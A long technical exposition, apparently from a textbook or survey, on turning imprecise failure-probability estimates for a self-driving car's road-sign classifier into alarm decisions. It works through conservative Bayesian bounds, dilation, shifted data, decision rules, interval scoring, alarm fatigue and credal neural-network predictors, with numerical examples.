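A prior that is pessimistic about one quantity can be optimistic about another. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* for two quantities, the confidence that a failure rate is below a bound and the expected failure rate. This matters for monitoring because the cost threshold applies to the expected failure rate.

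Suppose the engineer is 50% confident that the classifier's failure rate is at most 0.01, and the classifier has read five signs correctly. The prior that gives the least confidence that the rate is at most 0.05 puts half its weight on 0.01 and half just above 0.05. After the five readings, this prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.028, so there is no alarm. But a prior with its second half at about 0.215 also fits the engineer's belief, and it gives an expected rate of 0.059, which calls for an alarm. Using the first prior for the expected rate, because it was the worst case for the confidence, would therefore cause a missed alarm.

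Answering the two questions also takes very different amounts of data. With the same 50% prior confidence, seven correct readings bring the highest possible expected rate below 0.05, but reaching 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.05 takes 72 correct readings.

Salako and Muhammad derive the worst case for a third quantity, the probability that software will handle its next *m* demands without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor wants this probability to be about 0.99 for the next 46 demands. A uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, the worst case requires 46,861. The uniform prior requires about a tenth as many demands only because of its exact shape within those ranges, for which the assessor may have no evidence.

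They also show that the worst-case bound can become useless after a single failure. Suppose the engineer is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01 and knows nothing else, and the classifier misreads 1 of 1,000 signs. One prior that fits this belief puts 90% of its weight on a rate of exactly zero. The misreading rules out zero, so all the weight moves to the rates that held the other 10%, which could be anywhere up to 1. The upper value for the next sign is then 1, even though the classifier read 999 signs correctly. If the engineer also assumes that the rate is at least one in a million, the upper value is only about 0.01.

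Salako and Muhammad defend the extreme result because it shows how little the stated beliefs rule out. This helps someone writing a safety case, who can then look for the missing evidence. A monitor, however, has to either raise an alarm or not while the car is moving. If an engineer forgot to specify a minimum failure rate, the first misreading would set off a permanent alarm.

### Records that leave out the type of error

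Operating records often lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. A log might show that the monitor made an error but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed one. To establish that an intervention was unnecessary, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show whether the car needed to brake.

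Applying CBI to the total error count can be too optimistic when the assessor lacks this detail, because the worst-case prior may not cover the missing information. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is very low, and the monitor then makes one error. Under one prior that fits this belief, monitors with low error rates raise a few false alarms but never miss a hazard. If the error was a missed hazard, then under this prior the monitor does not have a low error rate, and no later success can restore the assessor's confidence. An assessor whose log records only "one error" cannot detect this case, because the error could have been a false alarm.

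The two analyses give the same result when there are no errors. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Even if each type of error has a small minimum probability, restoring 95% confidence requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions when the assessor takes the error's type into account, about a thousand times as many as under the analysis of the total. The targets in this example are far stricter than a cost threshold of 0.05, so the gap would differ in size for the road-sign classifier.

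When the types of the errors are unknown, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst case for every possible split between false and missed alarms and use the lowest confidence. With two such errors, the assessor would check two false alarms, one of each, and two missed alarms. This method does not deal with wrong labels.

If there is any doubt that successive decisions are independent, the worst-case confidence in their model rises at first and then falls toward zero as the error-free record grows. A very long clean record could come from a persistently easy stretch of driving, which is weak evidence of how often the monitor will fail elsewhere.

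### Dilation

In the blur example, a flag widened the interval but the absence of a flag narrowed it. Sometimes every possible observation widens the interval. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in a 1993 paper.

Suppose labelled data show that the classifier misreads exactly 4% of signs. A supplier then adds a sensor light that comes on for half of the images, but nobody has compared the light with the misreadings. All the misreadings might happen while the light is on, which would make the failure probability 0.08 with the light on and 0 with it off. Or it could be the other way round. When the monitor starts using the light, its failure probability therefore widens from exactly 0.04 to a range of 0 to 0.08, whether the light is on or off.

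Without the light, the monitor raises no alarms, and the expected loss per sign is 0.04 × 19 = 0.76. With the light, the upper value is always 0.08, so the monitor raises an alarm for every sign, and the expected loss is 0.96. The engineer would be better off without the light. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

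One reply is that the wider interval correctly describes what the engineer knows. The 4% is an average over all images, and the data don't show how the misreadings divide between images with and without the light. Keeping the estimate at 0.04 would mean assuming that the light is unrelated to misreadings. If the engineer has evidence for that assumption, the set should reflect it, so the interval won't widen. If not, a labelled sample that records the light would show how the two are related.

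This reply explains the interval but doesn't reduce the loss from the extra alarms. The engineer can avoid them by comparing complete policies before looking at the light. Ignoring the light and never raising an alarm has an expected loss of 0.76 per sign. Raising an alarm only when the light is on could have an expected loss as high as 1.26, if all the misreadings occur when it is off. The policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss is therefore to ignore the light until someone has tested it. But a monitor that follows this policy no longer acts on its updated interval.

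More data do not always remove the problem. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen contrast dilation, a short-run effect, with results showing that different priors eventually lead to the same conclusions. But in *Divisive conditioning* (1997), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman found that dilation also appears in the limit of large samples in certain robust Bayesian models. In the sensor light example, a million more images would not help if nobody recorded which ones the classifier misread.

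### Evidence from the old distribution

All these methods for learning a failure rate assume that the old data are relevant to the new conditions. Bernard's version of the imprecise Dirichlet model, for example, assumes that past and future observations are random samples from the same population.

Suppose the classifier misread 100 of 10,000 daytime signs. With *s* = 2, the imprecise beta model gives a failure rate between 0.0100 and 0.0102. The fleet then starts driving only at night, when the classifier misreads 8% of signs. The interval is narrow, but the true rate is now almost eight times its upper value. Even if someone checks every night-time sign and the engineer adds the results to the old counts, the upper value will not exceed 0.05 until the classifier has read about 13,300 night-time signs and misread more than 1,000 of them.

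The engineer could instead discard the daytime record when night falls. The upper value would return to 1, and the monitor would raise alarms from the first sign. If the classifier worked just as well at night, this would cause at least 38 unnecessary alarms before the upper value fell below 0.05. A compromise is to count each daytime image as one-hundredth of an image. The old record then counts as one misreading in 100 images, and the upper value starts at 0.029. At a night-time failure rate of 8%, the upper value would rise above 0.05 after about 70 signs. But the engineer can't determine from the daytime data whether one-hundredth is the right weight.

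Contamination sets keep uncertainty about the sample separate from uncertainty about the shift. With *e* = 0.03, the upper failure rate is 0.97 × 0.0102 + 0.03 = 0.0399, and a million daytime images with the same observed failure rate would lower it only to 0.0397.

Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality and now moves to city B. The assessor has the same 90% prior confidence that the car meets its goal in city A, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver in city B. If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous in B than in A, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car must drive another 19 million miles in B without a fatality. At 80% confidence, it must drive 170 million, more than the 69 million that were enough in A, because the assessor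 no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car meets its goal in B.

More driving in city A can't make up for this. At 80% confidence, the car always needs at least about 160 million miles in city B, and beyond a certain point that requirement rises as the record in city A grows. In the worst case, a very long clean record means the car is exceptionally safe in A, so it could still be much more dangerous in B. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their 2026 results to periods between significant changes in the software or its environment.

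## Turning an interval into an alarm

A monitor that has an interval for the failure probability must still decide whether to raise an alarm. The decision is easy if the whole interval lies on one side of the cost threshold *t*. It is hard if the interval contains *t*, because an alarm then has a lower expected cost than silence under some distributions in the credal set and a higher one under others. This happens with the uninspected lenses, whose interval of 0.01 to 0.08 contains *t* = 0.05.

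### Rules that always give an answer

As before, the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a missed failure. At failure probability *p*, raising an alarm therefore has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and not raising one has an expected loss of 19*p*.

Under the upper-probability rule, the monitor raises an alarm whenever *U* > *t*. If the true distribution is in the set, the monitor therefore always raises an alarm when the risk is above *t*. It can still miss individual failures, because with an upper value of 0.04, up to one in 25 of the images it passes may be misread. The rule also costs more than silence if every lens turns out to be clean, at 0.99 per sign instead of 0.19.

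The Gamma-minimax rule compares the worst expected loss of each action. Silence is at its worst when the failure probability is *U*, and an alarm is at its worst when it is *L*. With general costs *F* and *M*, the monitor raises an alarm when

(1 − *L*)*F* < *UM*.

Dividing both sides by *F* + *M* turns *F* into *t* and *M* into 1 − *t*, so the condition becomes

(1 − *t*)*U* + *tL* > *t*.

The monitor compares a weighted average of the two bounds with *t*, and the weights depend on how bad each error is. When a missed alarm is 19 times as bad as a false one, the upper bound has a weight of 0.95, and the rule is almost as cautious as the upper-probability rule. The two rules can give different results only if *U* is between 0.05 and 0.0526. When the two errors are equally bad, *t* is 0.5 and the monitor raises an alarm only if the midpoint of the interval is above 0.5. An interval from 0.3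 to 0.6 then causes no alarm, although its upper bound exceeds the threshold. A worst-case rule protects against whichever error is worse, which can be the false alarm. For example, if the alarm triggers emergency braking on a highway and a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed one, the lower bound has most of the weight.

Gamma-minimax also depends on the loss from a justified alarm, which *t* alone does not determine. Doctors face a similar choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, such as surgery on a tumor that may be malignant. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a treatment that neutralizes the disease, so the patient's welfare afterward is the same whether or not they were ill. The equivalent for the car is an alarm with a loss of 1 even when it is justified. If a missed failure has a loss of 20, the threshold is still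 1/20 = 0.05. But the worst loss from an alarm is now 1 whatever the lower value is, so the monitor raises an alarm exactly when 20*U* > 1, which is the upper-probability rule. With a threshold of 0.5, the same change in the losses would make the monitor test the upper value instead of the midpoint.

Minimax regret does not have this problem. The regret of an action is its expected loss minus that of the best action under the same distribution. For the road signs, wrongly staying silent has a regret of 19*p* − (1 − *p*) = 20(*p* − *t*), and a needless alarm has a regret of 20(*t* − *p*). *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) finds that regret in the medical problem depends on the distance from the threshold in the same way. If the interval contains *t*, the largest regrets are 20(*U* − *t*) for silence and 20(*t* − *L*) for an alarm. The monitor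 therefore raises an alarm when the midpoint (*L* + *U*)/2 exceeds *t*, whatever the ratio of the loss from a missed alarm to the loss from a false one.

The midpoint for the lenses is 0.045, so Gamma-minimax raises an alarm but minimax regret doesn't. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) prefers regret because it compares an action with what was achievable, and calls looking only at the worst outcome "ultra-pessimism". But an engineer who has promised that the car won't drive on while the risk may exceed 0.05 can't use the midpoint, because giving no alarm breaks that promise if every lens has scratches.

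### Rules that can leave the choice open

Other rules discard only actions that are clearly worse. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main ones. Under interval dominance, the monitor discards an action if its lowest expected loss is larger than another action's highest. Under maximality, which Walley favored, it discards an action if some other action has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. Under Levi's E-admissibility, it keeps only the actions that are best under at least one distribution in the set.

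Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two actions. For the road-sign costs, interval dominance agrees with them too. Under all three rules, the monitor raises an alarm if *L* > *t*, stays silent if *U* < *t*, and makes no decision if *t* lies between *L* and *U*. These are the results of the different rules for five intervals.

| Interval | Upper probability | Gamma-minimax | Minimax regret | Dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
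|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.04 | silence | silence | silence | silence |
| 0 to 0.052 | alarm | silence | silence | undecided |
| 0.01 to 0.08 | alarm | alarm | silence | undecided |
| 0.03 to 0.144 | alarm | alarm | alarm | undecided |
| 0.06 to 0.09 | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |

Interval dominance gives the same result here only because a higher failure probability raises the expected loss from silence and lowers the expected loss from an alarm. Suppose instead that the fallback adds a loss of 1 and reduces the loss from a misread sign from 25 to 5. An alarm then has an expected loss of 1 + 5*p* and silence 25*p*, so the threshold is still 0.05. If the interval is 0.055 to 0.09, an alarm is better at every value in it. But the highest expected loss from an alarm is 1.45 and the lowest from silence is 1.375, so interval dominance does not settle the choice. The rule does not account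 for both losses depending on the same unknown probability. Maximality is therefore the better choice for a monitor, and with two actions it is no harder to compute.

The rules diverge further when there is a third action. Suppose the car can also slow down slightly, with a fixed loss of 0.97 per sign. No failure probability makes this the best action, because silence has an expected loss of at most 0.95 when the probability is at or below 0.05, and an alarm has an expected loss of less than 0.95 when it is above 0.05. But for the interval from 0.01 to 0.08, the worst expected losses are 1.52 for silence, 0.99 for an alarm and 0.97 for slowing down, so a Gamma-minimax monitor would slow the car. Slowing down is also maximal, but it is not E-admissible.

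Troffaes has a similar example, with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. E-admissibility keeps three of the bets, maximality four and interval dominance five. Gamma-maximin (Gamma-minimax stated in gains) selects a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, although that bet is not the best at any probability in the range. Choosing at random between two of the other bets has an expected payment of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. For the road signs, raising an alarm on a random 95% of images has an expected loss of 0.95 at every failure probability, which is lower than the loss from slowing down. However, the car might then stop for one image and not for an identical one, which few engineers would want to explain to a regulator.

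### What to do when the rule leaves the choice open

A car keeps moving while its monitor is undecided, so an undecided result means no alarm unless the engineer specifies otherwise. If the default is an alarm, the rule is the same as the upper-probability rule. If the default is silence, the monitor raises an alarm only when *L* > *t*, which makes it less cautious than one that uses a single estimate from inside the interval.

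Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that the standard rules don't control how many options they return, and propose regret-based rules that keep to a fixed number. With a limit of one, the monitor always gives an answer. But an undecided result is most useful for identifying the images for which more information could change the decision, and forcing an answer discards that information.

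A garage inspection would provide that information for the uninspected lenses. If the monitor raises an alarm for every sign, the expected loss per sign is 0.99 with a clean lens, 0.97 with a greasy one and 0.92 with a scratched one. If an inspection shows that the lens is clean or greasy, the monitor can stay silent, which reduces the expected loss to 0.19 or 0.57 respectively. An inspection that costs as much as 500 false alarms therefore recovers its cost after 625 signs if the lens is clean and 1,250 if it is greasy. If the lens is scratched, the monitor continues to raise an alarm for every sign and the cost is not recovered.

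When the result is undecided, the monitor has only seconds to gather more information. It can wait for another frame as the car approaches the sign, as Vardal and colleagues suggest for a video stream. This helps if passing glare caused the wide interval, but not if the training data lacked that type of sign, because every frame will show the same unfamiliar sign. The monitor therefore needs a deadline, such as the last point at which the car can brake comfortably, after which it treats an undecided result as an alarm.

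### When an interval only lowers the threshold

Suppose the monitor computes its upper value from a point estimate *p̂* as *U* = *g*(*p̂*), where *g* is strictly increasing. Then *U* > *t* exactly when *p̂* > *g*⁻¹(*t*), so the monitor raises alarms for the same images as one that compares *p̂* with the lower threshold *g*⁻¹(*t*). The two monitors therefore have the same false alarms and missed failures. Since this is true for every *t*, they also have the same ROC curve.

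A contamination set around each image's estimated failure probability is one example. With *e* = 0.03, the bounds are *L* = 0.97*p̂* and *U* = 0.97*p̂* + 0.03, so the rule *U* > 0.05 is equivalent to *p̂* > 0.0206. The lower bound also rises with the estimate, so the other decision rules reduce to point thresholds too.

| Rule | Equivalent threshold on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Upper probability | 0.0206 |
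| Gamma-minimax | 0.0222 |
| Minimax regret | 0.0361 |
| Point estimate without an interval | 0.0500 |
| Alarm only if the lower value exceeds *t* | 0.0515 |

An engineer could get any of these monitors by changing one number in the original program. Total variation balls, density-ratio bounds and Kullback–Leibler balls of a fixed size work the same way, because their upper values depend only on the estimate and never fall when it rises. (Where a formula reaches its cap of 1, the interval monitor can no longer distinguish between the riskiest images, so it may do slightly worse.)

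The argument also applies to safety margins. Subtracting 0.1 meters from every predicted distance to a wall produces the same alarms as raising the required distance from 0.3 to 0.4 meters. In the robust conformal method of Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, a larger total variation ball increases a single allowance that applies to all runs. The ball provides a reason for the size of the allowance and a guarantee for shifts inside the ball, but it can't make the monitor better at distinguishing dangerous runs from safe ones.

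For training, *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) similarly shows that a classifier's worst-case error rate depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate, and rises with the ordinary rate until the worst-case rate reaches 1. Below that point, minimizing either rate selects the same classifier.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, examine more generally whether a set of probabilities can lead to better decisions than a single one. They show that, for a fixed loss function, a suitable single distribution does as well as the whole set, provided it makes one action clearly best. When the only actions are alarm and silence, a single number is always enough, because the monitor can output any value above 0.05 to trigger an alarm. They also prove that with three or more actions,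 sometimes no single probability does as well as the set. Slowing down at a loss of 0.97 is an example, because no single probability would lead the car to do it.

They find another advantage of sets when the costs are not known in advance. For any forecast that differs from the true set, the true set does better under some loss function. A car might use *t* = 0.05 in town and *t* = 0.2 on a highway, where sudden braking is more dangerous. If the monitor stores the interval 0.01 to 0.08, it can apply either threshold, but a stored decision of "alarm" would be wrong on the highway.

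### When the width adds information

The equivalence fails when images with similar estimates have intervals of different widths. Suppose an ordinary image has an estimate of 0.03 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.04, and an unusual image has an estimate of 0.02 and an interval from 0.001 to 0.08. With a threshold of 0.05, the upper-probability rule raises an alarm only for the unusual image. No threshold on the estimate can do this, because any threshold low enough to flag the unusual image also flags the ordinary one.

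Whether this reduces losses depends on how often the classifier fails. The table gives the expected loss for 1,000 images of each kind, assuming a true failure rate of 0.03 for ordinary images and either 0.02 or 0.07 for unusual ones.

| Alarms | Unusual images fail at 0.02 | Unusual images fail at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 1,900 |
| Ordinary images only | 1,350 | 2,300 |
| Both kinds | 1,950 | 1,900 |
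| Unusual images only | 1,550 | 1,500 |

A point threshold can produce any row except the last. The last row is 400 better than the best point threshold if the unusual images fail at a rate of 0.07, but 600 worse if they fail at a rate of 0.02. Both rates are inside the interval, so using an interval can make the result worse even when the interval contains the true rate.

Wide intervals improve the alarms only if the images that have them fail more often than estimated. Suppose half of the unusual images have a true failure rate of 0.001 and the other half have a rate of 0.039. The wide interval correctly shows that the estimate of 0.02 is unreliable, since it is off by 0.019 for each of these images. But the average rate is still 0.02, so the losses are the same as in the first column of the table, and the extra alarms increase the total. There is some reason to expect failure rates to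 be underestimated under distribution shift. In the tests on absent subtypes described earlier, accuracy usually fell much further than confidence, so estimates based on confidence were too low. An engineer would still have to check that the intervals are widest on the images whose failure rates are underestimated.

Intervals based on counts automatically vary in width. Suppose the classifier misread 3 of 100 test signs in rain and none of 20 in snow. With *s* = 2, the imprecise beta model gives an interval of 0.029 to 0.049 for rain and 0 to 0.091 for snow, so the monitor raises an alarm only in snow. The upper values rank snow above rain, while the raw frequencies, 0.03 for rain and 0 for snow, rank rain higher. But a single uniform prior gives estimates of 0.039 for rain and 0.045 for snow, which also rank snow higher. A precise Bayesian monitor with its threshold at 0.042 would therefore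 raise the same alarms. The interval looked better here only because it was compared with raw frequencies, which ignore sample size.

### Scoring interval forecasts

It would be convenient to judge interval methods directly, before any alarm rule comes in. For point forecasts, statisticians use scores such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). If the true probability is *p*, the expected score of a forecast *q* is

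*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A score is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is always the unique best choice, as it is here.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that one cannot both judge beliefs by their closeness to the truth and represent them as sets of probabilities.

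Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove an easy-to-follow version. They require a truthful report to have at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster knows nothing and truthfully reports the interval from 0 to 1, the set includes certain failure and certain success, so this report must score at least as well as any other whichever outcome occurs. If a forecaster instead believes the probability is exactly 0.3, reporting 0.3 must score at least as well on average as reporting 0 to 1. Both conditions can hold only if the two reports get the same score for each outcome. The same reasoning applies to every forecast that does not claim certainty, so all of these forecasts must get the same score for a given outcome.

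Judging intervals by calibration has a similar problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls a set of point forecasts calibrated if their sum equals the number of events that occur. The natural version for intervals is that the number of events lies between the sum of the lower values and the sum of the upper ones. A thousand images with intervals from 0.02 to 0.04 should then contain between 20 and 40 failures. But a monitor that always outputs the interval from 0 to 1 would pass this test whatever happens.

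The replies to the 2012 theorem take into account the person who will use the forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson score an interval by the loss from the action it leads to, assuming the user follows Gamma-minimax. Under this score the true set is always among the best forecasts, but other forecasts can tie with it. For the lenses, the interval from 0.01 to 0.08 and the single number 0.08 both lead to an alarm, so they get the same score. However, the worst expected loss from an alarm is 0.99 under the interval and 0.92 under the single number, and 0.92 is too low if the lenses are clean. Fröhlich and Williamson would therefore call the interval calibrated but not the single number.

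Singh and colleagues restore strict propriety by adding randomness. The forecaster reports a set, and the user then draws random weights, uses them to average the set's extreme points, acts on the average and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. Since any weights could come up, misreporting either end of an interval risks a lower payment. This works only if the decision is sensitive enough to the report. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, upper values of 0.08 and 0.09 can both lead to an alarm under nearly all weights, so the payment hardly distinguishes them. Varying the threshold as well as the weights would help.

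In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the ordinary scores and examine which point forecasts each decision rule allows. Under E-admissibility, the allowed forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the forecaster's set, so a person who lists them all reveals the set. Gamma-maximin allows only one forecast. With the Brier score, it is 0.5 if the interval contains 0.5, and otherwise the end of the interval closest to 0.5. For rare failures, the cautious forecast under the Brier score is therefore the upper probability, such as 0.08 for an interval from 0.001 to 0.08. Another strictly proper score in the paper replaces 0.5 with about 0.58.

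An engineer choosing between monitors can avoid most of these difficulties by scoring the alarms instead of the intervals, because the losses from false and missed alarms don't depend on whether the monitor used a single probability or an interval.

### A fair comparison

Researchers often compare an interval monitor with a point monitor whose threshold they left unchanged, which can make intervals look much better than they are. In the normal example, after the shift, the point monitor with its threshold at 1.47 misses 68% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 7%. A hypothetical interval monitor that misses 40% of failures would appear 28 percentage points better, but its false-alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the point threshold to 0.84 also gives a 20% false-alarm rate and reduces the point monitor's misses to 44%, so the interval monitor's advantage at the same false-alarm rate is 4 percentage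 points.

The relevant comparison is therefore between the shares of failures that the interval monitor and a retuned point threshold miss on shifted data, when both have the same false-alarm rate on that data. Matching the rates on calibration data is not enough, because if haze widens the intervals on signs that the classifier still reads correctly, the interval monitor will raise more false alarms in deployment than in calibration, and some of its extra detections will come from that increase.

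Matching the rates on shifted data requires labels, which researchers have but engineers in the field usually lack. Even if an interval has no advantage once the rates match, it might help engineers choose a better threshold beforehand. To test this, researchers can use both methods to set thresholds on some shifts, such as haze and blur, and then measure the total losses on others, such as glare and snow, without further tuning. The same test would show whether a simple rule like "halve the threshold" does just as well.

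Both methods should also have the same resources. If five neural networks produce the interval, it should be compared with the average of those five networks, not with a single network, since averaging often improves predictions by itself. Small differences take a lot of data to confirm. If one monitor misses 40% of failures and the other misses 44%, each must be tested on about 1,200 failures for the difference to reach two standard errors, assuming they are tested on separate images. Testing both on the same images usually takes fewer, because the failures that both catch or both miss cancel out.

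### The cost of frequent alarms

So far, we have treated each false alarm as equally harmful, however many there are. In practice, people stop responding to a monitor that raises too many. Suppose a car passes 200 signs a day and the classifier misreads four of them. With the threshold at 1.47 and the original score distributions, the monitor raises about 14 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in six is genuine. With the threshold at 0.645, it raises about 51, and one alarm in 15 is genuine.

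The lower threshold detects 91% of failures instead of 70%. If each alarm is a warning the driver can ignore, this gain is lost once the driver responds less than 77% as often as before, since 0.77 × 91% is 70%. A driver who gets 51 false warnings a day could easily reach that point, and the false warnings would still be a nuisance. An automatic fallback doesn't depend on the driver's response, but a car that brakes 51 times a day for no reason creates risks for the traffic behind it. If these effects double the cost of each false alarm, the cost threshold rises from 0.05 to 2/21, or about 0.095.

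Some organizations can handle only a fixed number of alarms. If a remote operator can check 10% of images, the operator does best to check those with the highest risk. The threshold *t* then matters only if fewer than 10% of images exceed it. Otherwise only the ranking matters, and enlarging a contamination set for all images does not change which ones the operator checks.

For alarms about a whole deployment, an unnecessary response can be far more disruptive than a moment of braking. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) note in *Deciding When to Decide* that revising a deployed decision may require new validation, regulatory review and changes to other work. Their method, RADAR, therefore tests whether the current decision has become clearly worse than the best alternative, rather than whether the data have changed. In their example, a planner has divided a city into two police districts with equal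 demand. The boundary remains the best one if demand grows evenly across the city, even though the data change, but it needs to move if demand shifts from one part of the city to another.

RADAR first infers the planner's priorities from the original decision, since these are rarely written down. It then uses half of the new data to find a better decision and the other half to estimate how much worse the current one is. It raises an alarm if the estimated difference exceeds a tolerance by more than chance would explain. In simulations and in a police-zone planning problem, it distinguished harmful from harmless shifts more reliably than tests that ignore the decision. Its error guarantees hold for large samples, and it needs data from the new conditions.

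The same idea applies to the road signs. Suppose fog raises the classifier's failure rate from 1% to 4%. A shift detector could detect the fog, and a test of the failure rate could detect the increase, but silence would still have a lower expected loss than an alarm (0.76 against 0.96). Above 5%, an alarm has the lower expected loss, but the difference is small at first. An engineer who tolerates a regret of 0.2 per sign before interrupting the car would set the threshold at 0.06 instead of 0.05, because 20 × (0.06 − 0.05) = 0.2. If the engineer applies this threshold to the upper value, images with upper values between 0.05 and 0.06 no longer trigger alarms. If the set contains the true distribution, the expected loss from staying silent on these images is at most 0.2 per image higher than from an alarm.

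## Intervals produced by neural networks

Sorting the test signs by weather gave separate counts for rain and snow, and so intervals of different widths. Camera images arrive unsorted, so a monitor needs bounds for each image. Credal predictors are neural networks, or groups of them, that output a lower and an upper probability for every label. If the road-sign classifier reports "80", the upper probability of failure is one minus the lower probability of "80".

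### Minimum and maximum over an ensemble

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compares several credal predictors and proposes a new one. The simplest predictor it compares, the credal wrapper, uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The wrapper takes the minimum and maximum of the networks' outputs for each label, whereas an ordinary ensemble averages them.

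Suppose five networks give the label "80" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.94. Their average failure probability is 0.03, below the alarm threshold of 0.05. The wrapper's interval is 0.01 to 0.06, however, so the upper-probability rule raises an alarm. The rule does this whenever any network gives a failure probability above 0.05, so adding networks can add alarms but cannot remove any.

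Credal ensembling is a variant that uses all weighted averages of the networks' predictions and can discard outliers first. Suppose two networks give "80", "60" and "30" the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The wrapper's set also contains (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is not a weighted average of the two. Both sets have the same bounds for each label, so they lead to the same alarms unless some misreadings are more serious than others.

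Credal Bayesian networks instead vary the prior, which is the probability distribution over the network's weights before training. Löhr and colleagues used ten priors, averaged 20 sampled networks for each, and formed the credal set from these averages. The interval shows how much the answer depends on the prior. Training took more than 20 times as long as it does for a single ordinary network.

### Training for an assumed shift

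Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, train networks to output the bounds directly. An ordinary network computes a score for each label, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. Theirs computes a midpoint and a half-length for each score. To get the lower probability of "80", it uses the low end of that label's score and the midpoints of the others. With only two labels, a midpoint of 3 and half-length of 1 for "80" and a midpoint of 0 for "60" give

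lower probability = e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, upper probability = e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.98.

The failure probability is therefore between 0.02 and 0.12. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the images in each batch, but the lower ones only to the images with the highest losses (half the batch by default). If both used all the images, the two bounds would be the same. The final interval is the average over several networks.

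*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary networks but trains each on a different fraction of every batch, taking the most difficult images first. With five networks and batches of 128, the networks learn from the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 most difficult images respectively. The method, CreDRO, then takes the minimum and maximum of their predictions, as the wrapper does. Training on the most difficult half corresponds to the density-ratio set with *r* = 2, so it prepares a network for a different mix of the training conditions but not for conditions absent from training, such as snow.

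### Staying close to the best fit

A network's likelihood is the joint probability it assigns to the correct labels of all the training images. Its relative likelihood is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting network. Some methods form the credal set from the predictions of every network whose relative likelihood is at least α, so a smaller α can only widen the intervals. With α = 0.95, a network's log-likelihood on the whole training set can be at most log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.051 below the maximum, however many images the set contains.

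Researchers cannot search every possible network, so they train an ensemble and stop each network when it reaches the required likelihood. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, point out that such networks tend to cluster near the best fit. Their method needs only one trained network. It adds the same constant to one label's score on every image, and raises or lowers the constant until the relative likelihood reaches α. The two extremes give the bounds for that label. This takes little computation and works for large models that are impractical to retrain.

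For a monitor with two actions, however, decalibration does little more than lower the threshold. Adding a constant to a label's score multiplies the odds of that label by the same factor on every image. If the odds of "80" can fall by a factor of 1.5, a failure estimate of 0.03 has an upper value of 0.044, whether the image is clear or full of snow. The upper value exceeds 0.05 exactly when the estimate exceeds 0.034. By the equivalence argument in the previous section, the intervals can't improve the ranking of images with the same reported label.

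### Comparing an image with the training data

Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, estimate how much of the training data resembles the new image. One network turns the image into a short list of numbers. A second model, called a normalizing flow, estimates how common such a list is among training images with each label. Multiplying this density by the number of those training images gives a "virtual count" *n* for each label. With *k* labels, the probability of label *j* is

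(1 + *n*ⱼ) / (*k* + sum of all virtual counts).

They repeat this with several random seeds and form the credal set from the results. Suppose there are ten labels, and one seed gives virtual counts of 400 for "80" and 2 for all other labels together, while another gives 100 and 3. The probability of "80" is 0.973 or 0.894, so the failure probability is between 0.027 and 0.106. If the image resembles nothing in the training data, the virtual counts are close to zero under every seed and each label gets a probability of about 0.1. The interval for the failure probability is then very narrow, but it lies around 0.9. The method can still reject such an image because it abstains when the total uncertainty is too high.

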